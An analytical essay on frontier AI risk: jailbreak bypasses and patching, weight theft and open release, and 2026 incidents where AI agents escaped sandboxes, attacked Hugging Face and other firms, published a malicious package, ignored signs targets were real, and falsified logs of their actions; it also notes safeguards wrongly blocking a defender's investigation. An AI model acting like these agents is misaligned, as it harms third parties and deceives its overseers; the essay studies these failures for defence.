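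The harm can also jump. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their filters with a process of N steps, in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the attacker would have a 0.6 per cent chance of completing ten steps. A universal jailbreak that raised the chance per step to 95 per cent would raise the chance of completing all ten to 60 per cent, a hundredfold increase. The researchers stress that their model is only illustrative, and partial answers and other sources would soften the jump. The arithmetic is the same as for the 32-step network attack, except that the safeguard changes instead of the model's ability.

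Some layers survive such a bypass better than others:

| Layer | Against many separate attempts | Against one reusable bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stop few determined attackers | Fail for everyone who has the bypass |
| Filters | Stop most attempts | Fail for everyone until the developer updates them |
| Account monitoring | Can use the many blocked requests as a warning | Loses that warning; staff must recognise the exchanges themselves |
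| Access limits | Hold | Hold for functions that ordinary accounts cannot reach |
| Withdrawal of the model | Too drastic for isolated failures | Holds for every user at once |

Monitoring is the doubtful layer. A developer can notice people who search for a bypass, because they trigger the filters repeatedly, but people who receive a finished bypass may never trigger a filter. Access limits are the most independent layer because they do not depend on judging the content of a request, but they help only if the developer keeps the dangerous function away from the public from the start.

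### Patching

A developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards for all users at once, and filters are easier to change than the model they protect. Anthropic says that when US and UK government testers found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards, it used them to improve its filters. AISI's red team also passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

How much protection this gives depends on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks and how quickly attackers find new ones. If a developer takes D days to notice and fix a universal jailbreak, and attackers take T days after each fix to find another, attackers can bypass the safeguards for a fraction D/(D + T) of the time. If T is 60 days, that is about 3 per cent of the time with a two-day repair and 33 per cent with a 30-day repair. If T is only two days, it is half the time even with a two-day repair.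 T may be shrinking, since in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Most of D may be the time the developer takes to notice a jailbreak. The developer may hear within hours about a jailbreak that circulates on a public forum, but one that a few people keep to themselves could stay open for months, even if the repair takes an afternoon. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks are meant to shorten the time to notice them.

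Some jailbreaks cannot be fixed quickly. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The rating can be higher if the bypass exploits something so basic that a fix will take a long time. This criterion is similar to coping time, though the scale rates a bypass after somebody has found it.

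Patching a bypass does not take back answers that a user already has, and someone with a working bypass could collect 20 in an hour. For a biological weapon, the laboratory work that follows would probably take months and raise new questions, so losing access partway through would set the attacker back. But an attacker who wants a program to break into a network may have a working one before the developer starts on the repair.

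When a repair is not ready, the developer can still switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Withdrawal was fast and it worked, but it also cut off every legitimate user, and a company that expects this will hesitate to withdraw a model on its own.

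### Brittle safeguards or a rising price

One reading of these experiments is that safeguards are brittle. AISI broke every system it tried, and the best recent ones took less than a working day of expert time to break. Successful attackers against Anthropic's first design needed about 27 hours each, and anyone seriously planning mass murder could spend that long. Each new design looked sound until someone tried harder, and once a bypass is public, it makes the attack easier for everyone else. On this reading, a developer should assume that the filters will fail and ask what happens next, as the European stress tests did with diesel generators.

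Others see the increasing effort an attack requires as real protection. An attack that takes an expert seven hours excludes most people who would have tried for 10 minutes, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models provide an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widespread. Governments and companies can use that period to prepare, even if some misuse still occurs.

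Both readings fit the numbers, and which one matters more depends on the attacker. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is concerned with beginners, for whom finding a bypass is a serious obstacle unless someone gives them one. Its threshold for novel weapons is concerned with well-funded teams, which could easily spend seven hours or even several hundred on the search. The safeguards that have improved most are therefore better suited to the lower threshold, and they protect against beginners only while bypasses stay secret or short-lived.

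How long a safeguard delays an attacker also depends on rivals' models. If one company's system takes five hours to break and an equally capable one takes 30 minutes, an attacker who can use either needs only 30 minutes.

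## Experiments and records on stolen and openly released weights

An attacker who has a copy of the weights does not need a jailbreak. The filters, account monitoring, access limits and off switch that protect a hosted model all run on the developer's computers, so they cannot restrict a copy that runs elsewhere. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but people can remove them cheaply. One event therefore defeats every layer at once, a common-cause failure more complete than the flooding at Daiichi. RAND, which defined the security levels mentioned earlier, says that an attacker who has the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

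Nobody can undo the theft or open release of a model's weights. The developer cannot delete copies on other people's disks, and one surviving copy is enough to make thousands more. By contrast, an operator who vents gas from a reactor's containment can at least close the valve again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the risk from openly releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

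A copy can also become more dangerous over time. Its weights stay the same, but people can write new software to use with it, and the software around a model strongly affects what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer that tests a model before publishing its weights has to allow for tools that nobody has written yet.

Hardware is the main remaining limit. Large models need many expensive chips, which most people rent. A report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, noted that users of large or popular models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well take-down requests work. Such requests do nothing against a state or criminal group with its own computers. The hardware limit is also weakening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer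 graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

### Theft and the five security levels

Before publishing a model's weights, a company can test the model, weaken it or decide not to publish, but it has no such choice when the weights are stolen. The thief may also take a more dangerous version than the one customers use. For example, developers keep versions without refusals for testing, and a thief who took one would not have to remove refusals.

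*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard description of the problem of weight theft. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and recommends protections at five levels.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
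| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable state cyber forces |
| SL5 | The same forces when the theft is a top priority for them |

A developer at SL3 has reason to expect that a criminal gang will fail, but the level gives no assurance against a state.

Developers have described their security goals more clearly than the security they have achieved. Anthropic appears to leave out part of what SL3 should cover by excluding sophisticated insiders, and it recommends SL4 without promising to reach it alone. A first detailed standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It sets out requirements for data centres that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. None of these documents reports the result of a test in which a skilled team tried to steal the weights.

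The number of places that hold the weights matters as much as how well each place is secured. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres.

A developer can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave its network. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Copying it out takes about 83 minutes at 100 megabytes a second, but nearly six days at one megabyte a second. The limit gives security staff a coping time in which to notice the traffic and cut it off. It must still leave enough bandwidth to send customers their answers, and it does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

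The risk to the public depends on every company with a sufficiently dangerous model. Suppose five companies have one, and the yearly chance of theft is 1 per cent at four of them and 10 per cent at the fifth. The chance of at least one theft in three years is about 35 per cent. If the four careful companies made theft impossible, the chance would still be 27 per cent.

### The record of leaks

Weights have already leaked in less serious cases. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online and copies spread quickly. LLaMA was well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came through people the developer had given access to, rather than through a break-in.

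As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen any, since they would probably try to sell or publish them. It is much weaker evidence about states, which would have good reason to keep a theft secret. A company may also not know that its weights were stolen, because copying leaves the original in place.

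According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, senior US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and other Chinese companies of "stealing" from Claude and ChatGPT in July 2026. They meant distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, rather than theft of weights. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without a data centre break-in, so securing the weights does not prevent it. Transformer pointed out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

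Research methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. A thief with only the methods still has to train a model, which takes time and computing power. Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are a single large file, but they are much more useful to a thief right away.

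### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights for anyone to download. OpenAI released two of these open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers had mostly tested such models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a version someone else has altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described how, before the release, OpenAI instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

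The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version further in biology and another in hacking exercises, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They measured the results against o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields, and also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models.

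| Field | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology, outside tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking exercises | Worse throughout | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

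The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of its gains in biology came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser better. Neither change helped much with hacking, where the model failed mainly because it managed time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

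This comes closer to a deterministic stress test than anything in the frameworks described earlier. OpenAI assumed that the model's protection had already failed and measured what remained. The result depends on the assumed attacker, as a flood margin depends on the design flood. The true worst case could be worse than the one measured, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were small, that their tools were simple, and that restoring biology texts removed from the original training might have helped more. The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, because the team did not alter those models and so underestimated them.

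Their conclusion rested partly on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available, but they warned against relying on it alone. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at 100 on some scale, the best open model stands at 80, and each new release is only 3 points better than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release passes 100, and a rule based on marginal risk would never have required anyone to stop.

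### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also halved the amount of biology material in some of gpt-oss's training data. This made little difference, as the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested much more thorough filtering, on the reasoning that later training cannot uncover what a model never learned.

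The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A milder filter passed some flagged documents to a small classifier that decided which to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

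They then asked multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a version where the model could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

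The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen. The improvement was more than tenfold, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues said that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expected good training material to be the main obstacle, since the harmless dataset they used and its test had together cost more than $200,000 to build.

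The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. The researchers added that a person who can find such a document could also read it without a model. How much the weakness matters therefore depends on whether the attacker lacks the facts or the skill to apply them.

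The models were far smaller and weaker than frontier models, and the test measured recall rather than the ability to plan or carry out anything. Larger models might work out some missing facts from the chemistry and general biology that the filter leaves in. Filtering out cybersecurity knowledge is probably harder still, because breaking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. O'Brien and colleagues also cite evidence that filtering does not reliably remove tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

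In July 2026, UK AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety for open-weight models, and that the safeguards on recent ones had largely not hindered its tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software and networks.

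### How far open models are behind

If safeguards on open weights cannot be relied on, the remaining margin is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that can do the same things. AISI compared closed and open-weight models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task, and on the 32-step network attack described earlier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short tasks. On the network attack it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

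Other measurements use broader tests or later models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counted the days individual open models took to match earlier frontier scores.

| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
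| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General, from outside data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures do not form a trend, because the tests and methods differ. Even Epoch's May result is ambiguous, because it gives the average gap as four months or 8 index points, but at the frontier's reported rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

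The true lag may be longer than the public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private results may overstate the gap somewhat, because the companies that host open models for testers do not always run them at full quality. AISI's estimates of the lag may also be slightly too long, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

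How far behind Kimi K3 is depends on the measure. In July 2026 it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6 had in AISI's tests, which puts it roughly five months behind. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The single complete attack would worry someone defending a network with few protections, while a browser maker would be more interested in the browser test.

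The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter US rules on renting advanced chips and better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag from between three and six months to about nine months. That was a forecast, and Raschka's figure of 93 days came a few weeks later.

### A threshold as a date

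When a closed model reaches a capability threshold and comparable open-weight models follow within months, its safeguards keep the capability from attackers only until those weights are published. After that, they protect only against people who don't bother to download an open model.

This has arguably happened already in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability as a precaution and added safeguards. In June, GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, did about as well on AISI's short tasks. It was further behind on long attacks, so it did not fully replace the closed model, but the safeguards had protected a large part of that ability for only four months.

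If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical at the start of September 2026, open models would match it between January and April 2027. A nine-month lag would move that to June. These dates are rough, because AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026, and Astra came after those jumps.

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. The formula used earlier for portable generators can also estimate how many defenders would be late. If organisations typically need six months to fix their weak points, with the same spread of 0.4, then 84 per cent of them are late when the lag is four months, 35 per cent when it is seven and 16 per cent when it is nine. The six months is invented, but the share of late organisations does change steeply with the lag. A few months'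 difference decides whether most defenders are ready, and nobody can measure the lag that precisely.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. To prepare, software makers who used to have weeks between publishing a fix and shipping it would need to close that gap. The preparations needed against biological weapons are less obvious and would probably take years.

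Theft removes the interval before others gain a frontier ability, because a thief has that ability on the day of the theft. Defenders may not know that the theft has happened.

### Whether to release

Supporters of open release have a strong case for most models. Users can run open models privately, adapt them and pay only for computing, and no company can change or withdraw the model they depend on. Outside researchers, including those at AISI, can study how a model works, and some of AISI's safety research requires the weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

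That month, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff used open models. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could put an open model to work overnight, and most of the organisations that gangs attack do not. Closed developers could also have met Hugging Face's need by giving verified defenders access without the filters.

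The case against releasing weights rests on what happens when a developer's assessment of its model is wrong. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards. It could do this because it hosts the model, and had the weights been public, it would probably not have known. Suppose a developer has underestimated how dangerous its model is. If the model is hosted, the error might last a month before someone notices misuse and restricts access. If the weights are public, the error lasts until the world's defences catch up, which might take three years, or 36 times as long.

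Delaying the release of weights would keep many of the benefits. A developer could host a model for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights once it has that experience as well as test results. Users would have to wait, and would lack the privacy of a local copy until then. Delay also works only for developers who are willing to wait, and a competitor's release can make the wait pointless.

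The argument from marginal risk is good when an equally able model is already available and the new one is well short of any dangerous ability. It is weak near a threshold, when a developer cannot rule out that its model would be the first open one to cross it. For such a model, I think the burden should be on whoever wants to publish, because a developer can later reverse a decision to keep a model closed but not a decision to release its weights.

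## AI incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

A developer can lose control of what a model does even if its weights are secure. The closest thing AI has to an accident record is the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In these cases, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running software themselves, reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed and broke into other organisations' computers.

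Developers test and train agents in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. When they test hacking ability, they also switch off the filters in customers' versions to measure everything the model can do. A model under test therefore has fewer layers of protection than a released one, and containing it depends heavily on the sandbox.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

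In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 adds that agents ran code on 41 production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

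The sandboxes were assumed to be isolated, but they were not. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they all fetched software packages from one shared internal server. OpenAI had set it up partly as a protection, so that agents would not need to contact public package sites. The server linked the sandboxes to one another, gave agents a route to the internet, and held files that agents in later runs could pick up. As with the intake sensors at Onagawa, a safety measure opened a path. Agents exploited several flaws in the server over the weeks, and several protections depended on that one server.

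Communication between agents made the loss more sudden. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are separate, one gets out on average. If the first to succeed can tell the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 1,000 get out, because they can reuse its discovery as people reuse a published universal jailbreak.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

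| Date | Event | OpenAI's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team sees some of this activity around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails, and responders find that agents had administrator control | Rebuilds the server; restarts hacking tests on 7 July |
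| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | Asks, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Begins stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI match those stolen from Hugging Face | Blocks ExploitGym and tells Hugging Face |

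The repair in early July lasted about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The coping time was then about 76 hours, from the first new internet connection to the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. OpenAI's alert came eleven and a half days after the connection. If the alert had come on 8 July, a response within five and a half hours would have been fast enough.

Less than three hours after the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the main model's family had stopped by 23 July, but it later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

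OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This is hard to accept because agents had already found the same server in May and June, used it to communicate and got out through it. The incident also did not take an unusually large model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released the same month. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the case was a major warning shot and might be the last.

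### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest break-ins dated from April.

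Every prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the connection was open, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had misunderstood each other. The models behaved differently once they met real systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, but carried on.
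- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

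One misunderstanding had weakened two protections by leaving the network open and, through the false prompt, misleading the models' trained judgement, which might otherwise have held them back. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes the open connection, but Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, so an accurate prompt might not have stopped every run.

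A test that UK AISI ran in July supports this doubt. According to OpenAI, the institute deliberately gave GPT-5.6 Sol internet access so that it could download tools. The institute named several systems as out of scope but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet. The model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The weak point in this test was the description of what was allowed.

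Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but the company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It could not have relied on spot checks, because only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six runs that did.

### The September training run

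OpenAI announced tighter sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August, but on 20 September an agent got out again, this time during training. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent's task was to identify someone from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent a test question to a public chatbot. After that worked, it sent 18 more.

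OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but the monitoring caught it. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the alert came after 15 minutes, compared with eleven and a half days in July.

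Then the automatic stop failed. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the filtering gap and the broken stop had a common cause. They look like separate faults that nobody had found until both protections were needed to stop an agent. Training had not prevented the behaviour either, although the run's scoring already penalised it. OpenAI has since abandoned that model and added two independent blocks, and it says either one would have prevented the connection.

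OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, and 19 questions to a chatbot did little harm. But the company's account may have been incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

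### A record the companies keep themselves

All three accounts come mainly from the company responsible. METR's inquiry is the most independent. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by fear that they might discourage future invitations.

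The evidence has gaps. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A flooded reactor's gauges may be wrong because they are broken, but here agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, always on a small scale.

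The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looks for them. Anthropic found the April break-ins only because OpenAI had published the July ones, and by Anthropic's account the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Kahn counted dozens more OpenAI incidents disclosed since July, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer that has never searched its records would have nothing to disclose, so the absence of reports from other companies is weak evidence that their sandboxes are better.

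The 2026 incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often a catastrophe will happen, because there were few of them, most arose at two companies within a few months, and none was catastrophic. They provide better evidence about isolation and monitoring than about biological weapons or stolen model weights, which played no part in them.

Outside bodies collect incidents, but they depend on what companies publish. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary of press coverage. It makes the case easy to find but adds no investigation. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI explained its late disclosure by saying there was no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training and testing. That is a real gap, but a company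 can tell a forum's owner that its agent has taken over the forum without waiting for a standard.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate root causes after serious incidents. They would ask which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts sooner, based on a narrower investigation.

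### Pauses, halted tests and withdrawn models

The companies' responses were coping measures, and most of them had to be worked out during the emergency.

| Response | Prepared or improvised | Length and main cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks ExploitGym, July | Improvised; it was still building a company-wide tool for halting runs by type in August | Still off in August; loss of a test of hacking ability |
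| Anthropic stops hacking tests, July | Improvised, within a day | Loss of new measurements |
| OpenAI's first training pause, from late July | Improvised | Two weeks; later models |
| Automatic stop of a training run, September | Prepared, but failed | About two and a half hours until the manual stop |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Partly prepared, with new alert rules | 11 days; training and internal use of the best models |
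| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Improvised, under a government order | 19 days; every user lost access |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its framework already provided for withholding a model | A later release |

A developer that stops testing hacking ability while continuing to train cannot tell when a new model crosses a capability threshold. Pausing training too avoids this problem but delays other work. Customers hardly noticed OpenAI's first pause, which covered training only. The technology site tbreak, which examined the pause's effect on the United Arab Emirates, expected customers to notice later, as new models arrived more slowly.

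OpenAI would end the second pause in training only after it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own sandboxes again. It set teams of agents to break out, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The August improvements had therefore left more than one route open, and repairing a single filter would not have been enough. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

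This is the best evidence in the record that a pause can improve safety as well as provide time, but it comes from the company that wanted to restart. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year. Among other weaknesses, it had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Monitoring was the layer that worked in September, so a flaw in it would matter more than another sandbox flaw.

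OpenAI also tested its monitoring before it redeployed one internal model, by replaying situations in which the model had previously misbehaved with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Because a replay covers only known misbehavior, it cannot show how the system would handle a new kind. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in has the same limitation. Even so, a day would have been more than enough time for staff who could stop the runs in a few hours.

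Unlike the other responses, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June was caused by a US government order over a suspected bypass, and it came before either company had found the break-ins. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* mentions that the administration had sought to limit access to such models on national security grounds. If Anthropic had already been able to verify users' nationality or restrict a single function, the order would have disrupted its customers much less.

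Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra disrupted customers less, because they lost nothing they were already using. But withholding a release protects only against misuse by outsiders. In all three cases above, the models were in tests or training, and a company that keeps a model for internal use still has to contain it.

### Defences outside the companies

In nuclear safety, the fifth level of defence is an emergency plan for people outside the plant. The three AI cases offer some evidence that the security of outside organisations took its place. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, with important help from its own AI. By the time OpenAI called with a list of stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. PyPI's security system automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. Both defences already existed, and neither depended on the AI developer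 noticing anything.

They did not prevent all the harm. The package reached 15 systems within that hour, including a security firm's scanner that installed packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the firm's credentials this way and used them to get into more of its systems. The two victims that noticed nothing were perhaps more typical than Hugging Face. Anthropic's models got in with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so ordinary security work would have helped these organisations against human attackers too.

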